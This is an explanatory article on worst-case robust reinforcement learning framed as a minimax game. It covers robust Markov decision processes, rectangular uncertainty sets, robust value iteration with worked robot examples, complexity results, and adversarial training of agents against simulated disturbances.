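# Worst-case robustness as a minimax game in reinforcement learning

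## What does it mean to train an agent for the worst case?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Training usually aims for good average performance, so the agent practises in one or more simulated environments until its expected reward stops rising. In worst-case training, the designer first decides which conditions the agent might face, then looks for the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of them. This turns the problem into a game between the agent and an opponent that sets the conditions. Much of the theory comes from statistics, game theory and control engineering, and is older than reinforcement learning.

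Training for the worst case is meant to protect an agent against differences between the model it learns from and the system it will act in. Engineers often train robot controllers in simulators because trials on a real machine are expensive, but no simulator captures every physical detail of the machine. This mismatch, which *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Moos, Hansel and colleagues, 2022) calls the sim-to-real gap, can make a controller perform much worse. Models estimated from a limited record of past events present the same difficulty, because a policy that is optimal for the estimate may do badly in a system that differs from it only slightly.

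### The objective

The standard model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a starting distribution over states, and transition probabilities $P$, which give the chance of each next state for every pair of current state and action. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to determine those chances; the earlier history adds nothing. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions. It may choose at random, and it may use a memory of everything that has happened so far. A policy that looks only at the current state is stationary. The return of a policy is its expected total reward,

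$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

An ordinary reinforcement-learning problem takes a single $P$ for granted. This is the nominal model, the one environment model that the designer thinks most likely, such as the unmodified simulator. Worst-case training puts an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ in its place: the collection of environment models or disturbances that the policy should withstand. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives a simple way to build one. Start from the transition frequencies in a dataset and admit every model whose probabilities all lie within some margin of those frequencies, with a margin for each transition that depends on how often the data contain it. The objective is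 then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P).$$

The inner minimum is the worst-case return of $\pi$, the lowest expected return it gets anywhere in the set. The maximin policy makes that number as high as possible. An MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in an uncertainty set is a robust MDP. (Control engineers minimize a cost where reinforcement learners maximize a reward, so they write min-max for the same idea and speak of minimax design.)

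The formula contains no probabilities over $\mathcal{P}$, so a model in the set counts as much as the nominal model even if the designer considers it a one-in-a-million possibility.

### Three floors

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a floor that may be dry, wet or icy, and must choose one of three walking policies before it finds out which. The left half of the table gives each policy's return on each floor, and the right half scores the policies in three ways.

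| Policy | Dry | Wet | Icy | Average return | Worst-case return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 20 | 0 | 83 | 0 | 40 |
| Careful | 80 | 60 | 10 | 73.5 | 10 | 20 |
| Crawl | 30 | 25 | 20 | 28.75 | 20 | 70 |

The average uses probabilities of 0.8 for a dry floor, 0.15 for a wet floor and 0.05 for an icy floor. Regret is the gap between a policy's return in an environment and the best return achievable there. On a dry floor, Crawl earns 30 and Fast earns 100, so Crawl's regret is 70.

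Each score ranks a different policy first. Fast has the best average. Crawl has the best worst case, since it earns 20 even on ice. Careful has the smallest maximum regret, since it never earns more than 20 less than the best policy for the floor. All three scores use the same nine returns, so the choice between them depends on what the designer should care about.

Compared with Careful, Crawl returns 50 points less on a dry floor and 35 less on a wet one, but 10 more on ice, which the designer expects one time in twenty. Moos and colleagues object more generally that robust optimization ignores information about how likely the conditions are, so its answers are too conservative when such information exists. In this example, if dry and wet floors keep their proportions to each other, the probability of ice would have to rise from 0.05 to about 0.83 before Crawl had the best average return.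 A designer who trusts the figure of 0.05 and cares about the average therefore has no reason to choose Crawl. It might suit a designer who has no idea how often the floor freezes, or whose robot would be wrecked by any return below 15.

If the designer removes ice from the uncertainty set, the worst-case returns become 20 for Fast, 60 for Careful and 25 for Crawl, so the maximin policy is now Careful. The robot and its returns on the other two floors are unchanged, but the maximin policy's average return under the original forecast rises from 28.75 to 73.5. Much of what people call the conservatism of worst-case training therefore depends on which conditions the designer includes in the set.

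### Nature as the second player

One can read the objective as a game in which the agent picks a row of the table and a second player, traditionally called "nature", picks a column. The game is zero-sum, so whatever the agent gains, nature loses. The order of moves also matters. In $\max_\pi\min_P$, the agent commits to a policy first, and nature chooses its column knowing that policy. The second player need not be a real opponent, though in some applications it is. Including it stops the designer from counting on good luck.

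A best response is the policy that scores highest against one fixed opponent, environment or distribution of environments. Fast is the agent's best response to a dry floor, Careful to a wet one and Crawl to an icy one. For nature, whose score is the agent's loss, ice is the best response to all three policies. The pair of Crawl and ice therefore has a special property: each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. Such a pair is a Nash equilibrium, and in a zero-sum game it is also a saddle point,

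$$R(\pi,P^*)\ \le\ R(\pi^*,P^*)\ \le\ R(\pi^*,P)\quad\text{for every }\pi\text{ and every }P\in\mathcal{P}.$$

In the table, this means the 20 in the bottom right corner is the highest entry in its column and the lowest in its row. This 20 is the value of the game. A policy's exploitability is how far its result falls below that value when the other player best-responds to it. Exploitability is 20 for Fast, 10 for Careful and 0 for Crawl.

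Many games have no cell in the payoff table where neither player can gain by switching. In a small example from Grand-Clément, the agent begins in a start state and takes one of two actions, which lead to a good state worth 1 or a bad state worth 0. It then returns to the start and chooses again. The first action reaches the good state with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, and the uncertainty set allows only $p=0$ or $p=1$. An agent that always takes the same action has a worst case of 0 per visit. An agent that flips a fair coin at each visit gets 1/2 per visit on average, whichever value of $p$ holds. Game theorists call such a random choice a mixed strategy, and here its worst case is strictly better than that of any fixed action, or pure strategy.

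Reverse the order, so that nature must declare $p$ before the agent chooses, and the agent simply takes the action that works and earns 1 per visit. So among stationary policies the max-min is 1/2 and the min-max is 1. The inequality always runs in this direction,

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{P} R(\pi,P)\ \le\ \min_{P}\max_{\pi} R(\pi,P),$$

because the player who moves second can adapt to the first. Equality is the interesting case. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that it holds for every zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies, provided that both players may use mixed ones. Later versions, among them Maurice Sion's of 1958, extend the result to suitable convex sets of strategies (sets that contain every blend of their members) and to payoffs that are, roughly, concave in the maximizer's choice and convex in the minimizer's.

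The gap at the fork arose because only the agent could mix its choices. If $p$ can take any value between 0 and 1, nature can choose $p=1/2$, which limits the agent to 1/2 whatever it does, and the max-min and min-max values are then equal. A gap can also result from the shape of the payoff. Suppose two players choose numbers between 0 and 1, with $x$ chosen to maximize $(x-y)^2$ and $y$ to minimize it. If $x$ is chosen first, the second player can match it and the payoff is 0. If $y$ is chosen first, the safest choice is 1/2, and the other player then picks 0 or 1 for a payoff of 1/4. The gap exists even though both players choose from convex sets, because the payoff is convex in $x$ and the minimax theorem requires it to be concave.

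The return of an MDP need not be concave in the policy $\pi$ and convex in the transition model $P$, because the probability of a path of several steps is a product of several action probabilities and several transition probabilities. Grand-Clément stresses that von Neumann's and Sion's theorems therefore do not apply directly. The max-min and min-max values are still equal for stationary policies when the uncertainty set is closed, convex and rectangular, but this needs its own proof. Rectangular means that nature can choose the worst transitions separately for each state. Grand-Clément also shows that, for a closed uncertainty set, the two values are equal exactly when some policy and some model are best responses to each other.

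Even where an equilibrium exists, a best response to one player's equilibrium strategy need not be an equilibrium strategy for the other. In the fork with $p$ free to vary, every policy is a best response to $p=1/2$, including the policy that always takes the first action, whose worst-case return is 0. A designer who finds the worst model and then solves it as an ordinary MDP may therefore get a policy with no robustness. Conversely, every $p$ is a worst case for the coin-flipping agent, but if nature chose $p=1$, the agent would do better to stop flipping.

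The fork also shows how memory can improve the worst-case return. When $p$ is either 0 or 1 and stays fixed, one trip reveals its value, so an agent that flips a coin on the first trip can choose correctly on every later one. With a discount factor of 0.9, its worst-case return is about 4.29, compared with 2.37 for an agent that flips a coin at every visit and 4.74 for one that knows $p$ from the start. If the set also includes $p=1/2$, the advantage disappears, because in that case the agent can learn nothing that improves its choices. In the objective above, nature fixes the model once. Allowing nature to change it during the run is a separate modelling decision.

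Mixed strategies connect the worst case with the average. A mixed strategy for nature is a probability distribution over models, like the forecast of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Statistical game* describes the statistical version, in which nature chooses a distribution over random processes and the statistician chooses a decision rule, possibly a randomized one. When nature may mix and both orders of play give the same value, the maximin policy also maximizes the average return under the distribution least favourable to the agent. For the three floors, that distribution puts all its weight on ice. Domain randomization trains on environments drawn at random from a distribution the designer chooses and maximizes average return, whereas in a worst-case method an adversary chooses the distribution.

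### Before deep reinforcement learning

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, brought this way of thinking into decision theory. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950), someone must act knowing only that the true probability distribution belongs to a given class. For example, an inspector must accept or reject a lot of goods after examining a sample, without knowing what proportion of the lot is defective. Wald distinguished rules that minimize the average risk, which he called Bayes solutions, from rules that minimize the maximum risk, and he interpreted the problem as a zero-sum game in von Neumann's sense. His class of distributions corresponds to the uncertainty set. He also let the experimenter choose each round of observations based on earlier ones, so his decision rules resemble policies with memory. According to a biography of Wald at the University of St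 Andrews, opinions differ on how much he owed to von Neumann's 1928 paper. The version of his minimax rule for gains instead of losses, which chooses the option with the best worst outcome, is now known as Wald's maximin rule.

The alternative that picks Careful in the table is to minimize the largest regret, and the usual reference for it is Leonard Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Savage later turned away from this approach. The later edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) lists minimax rules among "ill-founded frequentistic devices" and argues that careful study leads back to personal probabilities. The main philosophical objection to worst-case design is still that a person who can say how likely ice is should use that probability.

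Control engineers arrived at the same game from the side of stability. In H-infinity control, which emerged in the 1980s, the designer wants a controller that keeps an error signal $z$ small in the face of a disturbance $w$ of unknown form. Writing $u$ for the control input and $\eta$ for the tolerated ratio of error to disturbance, the problem is

$$\min_{u}\max_{w}\int_0^\infty \big(z^\top z-\eta^2\,w^\top w\big)\,dt .$$

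If the controller keeps this quantity at or below zero, the total squared error is at most $\eta^2$ times the total squared disturbance for every disturbance. The second term penalizes the adversary for using large disturbances, so a large disturbance counts against the controller only if it causes a proportionally large error. The bound also implies, by the small-gain theorem, that the system stays stable under any stable modelling error whose amplification is below $1/\eta$. Moos and colleagues refer to a book by Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard for the full treatment of H-infinity control as a dynamic game, which the two players play continuously over time. Meanwhile, operations researchers were studying MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities, work that Grand-Clément traces back to 1973.

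Morimoto and Doya (2005) extended the control game to learning agents in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, which followed a shorter conference paper of the same title. They treated a modelling error as a disturbance to the model. They pointed out that independent Gaussian noise, the usual assumption, represents this disturbance poorly because the deviations that a wrong model produces can be strongly correlated. Their design learns an actor that chooses the control, a disturber that chooses the worst disturbance, and a critic that estimates the value of each state for both. As in the integral above, the game penalizes the disturber for the force it uses, and it has no solution if the penalty is too small.

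Morimoto and Doya tested the idea in the conference paper on a simulated pendulum. Near the upright position, where the equations are almost linear, the learned controller and disturber came close to the analytic solution from H-infinity theory. Both the robust controller and a standard one also learned the harder task of swinging the pendulum up from below, with a weight of 1 kilogram and a friction coefficient of 0.01. When the weight was changed to 3 kilograms and the friction to 0.3, the robust controller still swung the pendulum up and the standard one failed. On the original pendulum, though, the standard controller needed fewer swings. The evidence is thin by later standards. Morimoto and Doya tested only one altered pendulum, in simulation, and compared the robust controller only with one trained on the original pendulum, not with one trained on pendulums of many different weights.

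## How is a worst-case policy computed when the uncertainty is written down?

If a designer can list the agent's states and actions and write down the uncertainty set, a computer can calculate the maximin policy without trial and error. It uses a version of dynamic programming, the standard way to solve an ordinary MDP, which calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, adapted dynamic programming to robust MDPs in papers published in 2005. The adapted method works only for uncertainty sets of a particular shape, and many sets that a designer would naturally write down don't have that shape.

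### Rectangular uncertainty sets

Iyengar and Nilim and El Ghaoui assumed that nature can choose the transition probabilities separately for each pair of state and action. Write $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ for the distributions over next states that nature may use when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The uncertainty set then contains every combination of one distribution from each $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$:

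$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal{P}_{sa}.$$

Such a set is called state-action rectangular, or sa-rectangular. The name comes from the ordinary rectangle, where choosing a horizontal coordinate does not restrict the vertical one.

Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem relaxed this assumption in 2013. In their state-rectangular (s-rectangular) sets, nature still chooses separately for each state, but the probabilities for different actions in that state may depend on each other. The fork in the previous section is an example, because a single number $p$ set the odds for both actions and nature could not make both bad at once. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

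Suppose instead that a robot moves on a floor whose friction coefficient is unknown but the same everywhere. Nature then cannot choose the transitions in one state independently of those in another, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular in either sense. Designers often allow a separate coefficient for each state anyway, which makes the policy more cautious than it needs to be.

### The robust Bellman equation

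Suppose the agent has committed to a stationary policy $\pi$, and nature must find the worst transitions for it. If the set is rectangular, Grand-Clément explains, nature's problem is itself an ordinary MDP. Nature is now the decision maker, its available "actions" in state $s$ are the transition probabilities in $\mathcal{P}_s$, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Dynamic programming therefore applies, and the worst-case value of each state under $\pi$ satisfies

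$$v^\pi(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_s}\ \sum_a \pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v^\pi(s')\big].$$

The agent wants the policy that makes these values as high as possible. Its action probabilities in one state place no restriction on those in another, so it can also optimize state by state. This gives the robust Bellman equation:

$$v(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot|s)}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_s}\ \sum_a \pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

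For an sa-rectangular set, nature can minimize the term for each action separately. The agent then faces one worst-case number per action, and no weighted average of those numbers can exceed the largest, so it may as well pick a single action:

$$v(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

Let $T$ stand for the calculation on the right-hand side, which turns one list of state values into another. To solve the equation is to find a list that $T$ leaves unchanged. Take two lists $v$ and $w$ that differ by at most $c$ at any state. For any action and any distribution $p$, the two averages on the right differ by at most $\gamma c$, because the probabilities add up to one. Taking the minimum over $p$ cannot widen that gap, and neither can taking the maximum over actions. Therefore

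$$\|Tv-Tw\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|v-w\|_\infty,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest difference at any state. Mathematicians call such a map a contraction. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, repeated use of $T$ brings all starting lists together, and exactly one list $v^*$ satisfies $Tv^*=v^*$.

We still have to show that $v^*$ is the best worst-case value. For any stationary policy $\pi$, $v^\pi\le Tv^\pi$, because $T$ lets the agent replace its current choice in each state with a better one. Raising an entry of $v$ never lowers an entry of $Tv$, so applying $T$ repeatedly never lowers the list, which converges to $v^*$. Hence $v^\pi\le v^*$, and the policy that makes the maximizing choice at $v^*$ has worst-case value $v^*$.

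Robust value iteration turns this proof into an algorithm. For an sa-rectangular set it runs as follows:

1. Start with any value for each state, such as 0.
2. For each state and action, find the allowed distribution that gives the lowest expected reward plus discounted next value.
3. Give each state the value of its best action under those distributions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no state's value changes by more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$. The values are then within $\epsilon$ of $v^*$.

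With an s-rectangular set, steps 2 and 3 merge into a small zero-sum game at each state, which takes longer to solve. Policy iteration is an alternative that fully evaluates the current policy before improving it. Each round takes more computation because evaluating a policy means solving nature's MDP.

### The inner minimization

The extra work compared with ordinary value iteration is all in step 2. How hard that step is depends on the form of $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$. One common choice is a ball in total variation distance around the nominal distribution $\hat p$:

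$$\mathcal{P}_{sa}=\Big\{p:\ \tfrac12\sum_{s'}|p(s')-\hat p(s')|\le\delta\Big\}.$$

The total variation distance is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, so nature may move up to $\delta$. If the reward does not depend on the next state, nature does best to take probability from the next state with the highest value and give it to the one with the lowest. When the highest-value state runs out of probability, nature takes from the second highest, so sorting the states by value is enough to find the worst case.

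For example, suppose that three next states are worth 10, 6 and 0, with nominal probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their average value is 8.2. If $\delta=0.15$, nature lowers the first probability to 0.55 and raises the last to 0.25, and the average falls to 6.7. As long as the highest-valued state has at least $\delta$ of probability to lose, the result has a closed form:

$$\min_{p}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')v(s')=\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')v(s')-\delta\,\big(\max v-\min v\big).$$

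Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derive similar formulas for other ways of measuring distance. In each, the worst case equals the nominal average minus the radius of the ball times a measure of the values' spread. The formulas hold only when the radius is small enough that no probability falls below zero. In the example, the formula gives 0.2 for a radius of 0.8, but the true minimum is 0.6, because the best state has a probability of only 0.7 to lose.

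### Running or walking

In a simple example, a robot is either upright or fallen. Once it falls, it stays down and receives no more reward, so the fallen state has a value of 0. While upright, it chooses at each step between running, which gives a reward of 2, and walking, which gives a reward of 1. It receives the reward for a step even if it falls during that step. The discount factor is 0.9.

| | Reward per step | Nominal fall probability | Range | Nominal value | Worst-case value |
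|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 2 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.20 | 13.79 | 7.14 |
| Walk | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 9.17 | 7.87 |

An action that gives reward $r$ and leads to a fall with probability $q$ has value $v=r+0.9(1-q)v$ if the robot always takes it, so $v=r/(0.1+0.9q)$. Nature chooses the highest fall probability in the range, so the lower limits don't affect the answer. Total variation balls of radius 0.15 for running and 0.02 for walking would give the same worst cases.

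The nominal policy is to run and the robust policy is to walk. By walking, the robot gives up 4.62 under the nominal model and gains 0.73 in the worst case. The choice also depends heavily on one upper limit in the uncertainty set. Running has the better worst case until that limit passes about 0.17, and a designer might struggle to say whether it should be 0.16 or 0.18.

Robust value iteration starts with the upright state's value $v$ at 0 and repeatedly replaces $v$ with the larger of $2+0.72v$, for running, and $1+0.873v$, for walking.

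| Sweep | Run | Walk | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | Run |
| 2 | 3.44 | 2.75 | Run |
| 4 | 5.22 | 4.91 | Run |
| 8 | 6.63 | 6.61 | Run |
| 9 | 6.77 | 6.79 | Walk |
| 30 | 7.62 | 7.81 | Walk |

Running is the better choice for the first eight sweeps. Since the calculation started from zero, the value after $t$ sweeps is also the best worst-case return for a robot with only $t$ steps left. A robot with at most eight steps left should therefore run even when planning for the worst case, because it has little future reward to lose by falling.

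For an accuracy of $\epsilon=0.1$, the algorithm stops when the value changes by less than 0.01. This happens at sweep 30, when the value is about 0.06 short of 7.87. The guarantee for the resulting policy is weaker than the one for the values. The policy's worst-case value is guaranteed only to be within $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)=1.8$ of the best. Running also falls within that margin, so this bound alone could not rule out choosing it wrongly, although the algorithm settled on walking much earlier.

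### Randomization and stochastic games

In the example so far, nature can make running and walking as dangerous as possible at the same time. Now suppose the risk of falling depends on the ground. On ice, running leads to a fall with probability 0.20 and walking with probability 0.01. On boggy ground, where slow steps get stuck, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.03. Nature may choose ice, bog or any blend of the two. Each action's fall probability has the same range as before, but the two probabilities now depend on each other, so the set is s-rectangular and no longer sa-rectangular.

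The worst case is still 7.87 (on boggy ground) for a robot that always walks and 7.14 (on ice) for one that always runs. A robot that runs with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise walks gets 8.72 on boggy ground, on ice and on every blend of the two, and no other policy has a better worst case. Like occasional bluffing in a game, mixing the two gaits leaves the opponent no single weakness to exploit.

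The two versions differ in whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing the transition probabilities. If nature could first see whether the robot was running or walking, it would choose ice against running and bog against walking, and the robot could guarantee only 7.87. A stochastic game moves from state to state, with rewards and transitions that depend on both players' choices. Grand-Clément pairs sa-rectangular sets with stochastic games of perfect information, which are turn-based. The agent picks an action, nature sees it and picks the transition probabilities, and then chance picks the next state. He pairs s-rectangular sets with concurrent games, where both players choose simultaneously in each state. In a concurrent game, nature may know the agent's probabilities but not which action the agent has drawn, so being unpredictable helps the agent, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

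For a closed and convex s-rectangular set, Grand-Clément proves that some stationary policy is optimal, though it may have to randomize. For a closed sa-rectangular set, some optimal policy is both stationary and deterministic, even if the set is not convex. The probabilities in an optimal randomized policy can be irrational. In one of his examples, with two states and two actions, the agent must choose the first action with probability $\sqrt3-1$, about 0.73. Algorithms therefore compute a close approximation.

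Randomizing can also be unacceptable in practice. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024), in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, mention doctors, who would struggle to justify a treatment chosen by a coin flip, and self-driving cars, whose behaviour pedestrians need to predict. But requiring a deterministic policy can lower the worst-case guarantee. In their example, the best randomized policy guarantees 1/2, while every deterministic policy guarantees 0.

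An agent needs memory when it can learn something useful about future transitions from past ones. This can happen even in an s-rectangular set if the set is not convex, as at the fork when $p$ was either 0 or 1. If the set is not rectangular, the agent can also learn about the transitions in one state from what happens in another, as a robot that slips once learns about the whole floor.

### When the set is not rectangular

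The map $T$ is a contraction for every uncertainty set, so robust value iteration always converges, but without rectangularity the result may be wrong. A simplified version of one of Grand-Clément's examples shows why. The agent starts in state A or state B, each with probability 1/2, and acts once. The rewards depend on an unknown $p$ between 0 and 1, which is the same in both states. In A, the best action has an expected reward of $1-p$. In B, the agent chooses between a safe action with reward 0 and a gamble with an expected reward of $2p-1$.

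Dynamic programming solves each state separately. In A the worst value of $p$ is 1, so A is worth 0. In B the worst value for the gamble is $p=0$, so the agent plays safe and B is also worth 0. The algorithm therefore computes a worst-case return of 0. But $p$ cannot be 1 and 0 at once. If the agent gambles half the time in B, its average return there is $p-1/2$. A higher $p$ then raises the return in B by as much as it lowers the return in A, so the overall return is 1/4 whatever $p$ is. The best policy in B depends on how likely the agent was to start in A, and a method that solves B on its own cannot take that into account.

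For a convex set that is not rectangular, even calculating the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as problems grow. Grand-Clément shows this by adapting a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors. In the example, a traveller with no choices to make moves at random between $n$ towns joined by one-way roads, and earns 1 on each visit to the home town. Nature sets the probability of taking each road to make the traveller's return as small as possible. The probabilities of leaving each town must add up to one, and so must the probabilities of entering it. This condition limits the average time between visits home to $n$ steps, and nature can push the return down to its theoretical minimum, $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, only if the roads allow a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Deciding whether such a trip exists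 is NP-hard. The problem is difficult because the condition on entering towns links nature's choices in different towns. If nature could set the exits from each town separately, it would be solving an ordinary MDP.

Researchers have looked for uncertainty sets that link states and still allow dynamic programming. In *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove that only rectangular sets allow it for every possible reward function. Some other sets work when the reward never depends on the next state, such as those that build all transition probabilities from a few shared components that nature chooses separately. But they also show that for every such set, some rectangular set gives the same worst-case values, so the more elaborate model does not change the assessment of any policy.

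Another approach, the "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice" model of Shie Mannor, Ofir Mebel and Huan Xu, lets at most $k$ state-action pairs deviate from their nominal probabilities. This is less pessimistic than a rectangular set, where every pair may deviate at once, but harder to solve. Wu and colleagues prove that, even with only two deviations allowed, it is NP-hard to decide whether any deterministic policy has a worst-case reward above zero. If only the rewards are uncertain, an algorithm can efficiently find the best randomized policy, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard even when only one reward can change and the process lasts two steps.

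### A fixed model or a changing one

In the objective of a robust MDP, nature chooses the model once. This suits an unknown quantity that stays constant during the run, such as the weight of a load. A designer may also want a guarantee that covers things that change during the run, such as gusts of wind or an opponent's moves.

With a closed, convex and rectangular set, an adversary that can change the model at every step can do no more harm than one that must keep it fixed. Once the agent follows a stationary policy, nature faces an ordinary MDP, where a choice that varies over time is never better than the best constant one. The walking robot's lower bound of 7.87 therefore holds even if its chance of falling drifts between 0.01 and 0.03 from step to step. The agent also gains nothing from knowing that the model is constant.

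The distinction matters at the fork with $p$ equal to 0 or 1. If nature can choose $p$ again on each later trip, remembering the first trip no longer helps, and the agent can do no better than flip a coin every time.

A worst-case policy can be easier to compute when the adversary reacts to what has happened. In the Lightning model with uncertain transitions, evaluating a policy is NP-hard if the adversary fixes its deviations in advance. When the adversary and the agent can both react, dynamic programming finds the optimal policy efficiently. It can do this by including the number of remaining deviations in the state.

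Nature may also choose a new model for each episode and keep it fixed until the episode ends. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, show that the optimal policy must then depend on history. Over $M$ episodes, their learning algorithm's total shortfall against the best policy chosen in hindsight is at most of order $\sqrt{(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|)^K M}$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $K$ is the number of steps per episode. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks toward zero, but with ten states, two actions and ten steps, it becomes small only after well over $20^{10}$ episodes, or about ten trillion. Wang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this growth in general.

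### Policy gradients and regularization

Value iteration updates every state in every sweep, which is impossible in a problem with, say, camera images for states. Policy-gradient methods instead improve a policy through many small adjustments, each in the direction that raises its return. The robust version measures that direction under the worst model for the current policy:

$$\pi_{k+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\Big(\pi_k+\eta\,\nabla_\pi R(\pi,P_k)\big|_{\pi=\pi_k}\Big),\qquad P_k\in\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi_k,P).$$

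$\eta$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{Proj}$ turns the result back into valid probabilities. In the example with ice and bog, if the robot runs more than one step in ten, the worst model is ice and the update makes it run less. If it runs less often than that, the worst model is bog and the update makes it run more. With a small enough $\eta$, the policy settles near the optimal mixture. A full best response to either kind of ground would overshoot to always walking or always running.

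The slow part is finding the worst model again for each update. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for it when the uncertainty set is a norm ball, meaning that a standard measure of distance limits how far a model may be from the nominal one. The worst model differs from the nominal one in a simple way. With a small total variation ball, for instance, it shifts probability from the same highest-valued state to the same lowest-valued state for every action, and only the amount varies. The time per update then grows as $S^2A$, the same as without robustness, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. With general convex optimization, it grows as $S^4A$ for sa-rectangular sets and $S^4A^3$ for s-rectangular ones. In the paper's experiments, the new updates were about a hundred times faster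 than those of existing robust methods.

The same formulas connect robustness with regularization, the practice of adding a penalty to an objective to discourage extreme solutions. Esther Derman and coauthors had developed this connection in earlier work. For an s-rectangular norm ball of small radius, the worst-case value of a policy in state $s$ is

$$\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a)\;-\;\sigma_s\,\|\pi(\cdot|s)\|_q .$$

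The nominal value $Q(s,a)$ of each action is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The factor $\sigma_s$ grows with the radius of the ball and with the spread of the state values. The norm $\|\pi(\cdot|s)\|_q$ measures how strongly the policy concentrates on a few actions, and the choice of distance determines its exponent $q$. The expression contains no adversary, so an algorithm can maximize it like any other regularized objective.

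Suppose two actions have nominal values of 10 and 9, with $\sigma_s=3$, and the norm is the largest action probability. An agent that always takes the better action scores $10-3=7$. An agent that flips a coin to choose scores $9.5-1.5=8$, because nature's limited budget in this state does less damage when the agent uses each action only half the time. In their paper on s-rectangular sets, Kumar and colleagues show that the optimal policy always ignores actions whose nominal value is below a threshold. Depending on the norm, it plays the rest with equal probability or favours those furthest above the threshold.

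The penalty resembles entropy regularization, a common technique that rewards an agent for keeping its choices random so that it explores more. This suggests that ordinary regularized agents may be somewhat robust by accident. But practitioners usually tune the weight of an entropy bonus by hand, whereas $\sigma_s$ follows from the uncertainty set and differs from state to state. An arbitrary bonus therefore gives no guarantee for the designer's intended uncertainty set.

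The formulas can also cover conditions the designer never meant to include. In the policy-gradient paper, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that practical methods usually ignore the requirement that probabilities stay above zero, so the uncertainty set may contain absurd models and the policy may become needlessly conservative. For example, in a grid where the agent moves one square at a time, a plain norm ball includes models in which the agent jumps across the board. The paper on s-rectangular sets includes a correction that rules out transitions with a nominal probability of zero.

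## How is an adversary trained alongside the agent?

Robust value iteration does not suit a simulated walking robot. The robot's state consists of a dozen or more continuous numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and its transitions come from a physics engine that a programmer can run but not easily reduce to formulas. A designer can instead train a second neural network, the adversary, to find nature's worst choice by trial and error. The adversary and the protagonist (the agent that should become robust) train together in the simulator, and the adversary receives the protagonist's reward with the sign reversed.

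### Forces in place of modelling errors

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, carried Morimoto and Doya's control game over to deep neural networks. In their method, RARL, both players observe the true state $s_t$ at every step. The protagonist chooses motor commands $a_t$, and at the same moment the adversary chooses forces $f_t$ that push on fixed points of the robot's body. The objective is

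$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,f_t)\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot|s_t),\quad f_t\sim\nu(\cdot|s_t),$$

where $\nu$ is the adversary's policy. This is a zero-sum Markov game, another name for a zero-sum stochastic game. Because the adversary does not see the protagonist's command before it pushes, the game corresponds to an s-rectangular uncertainty set.

Pinto and colleagues wanted robustness to wrong masses and friction coefficients, not to pushing as such. They argued that listing every way in which a simulator might be wrong is infeasible, but that an error in the model acts on the robot like an extra force. Newton's second law shows why. Suppose the simulator gives a cart a mass $m$ and the real cart has mass $m+\Delta m$. Under a motor force $F$, the real cart's acceleration $\ddot{x}$ satisfies

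$$(m+\Delta m)\,\ddot{x}=F\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m\,\ddot{x}=F-\Delta m\,\ddot{x}.$$

The simulated cart therefore moves like the real one if an extra force of $-\Delta m\,\ddot{x}$ acts on it. If the real cart is 2 kilograms heavier and accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, the extra force is 6 newtons backwards. Higher friction also acts like an extra force, applied at the points of contact against the direction of motion.

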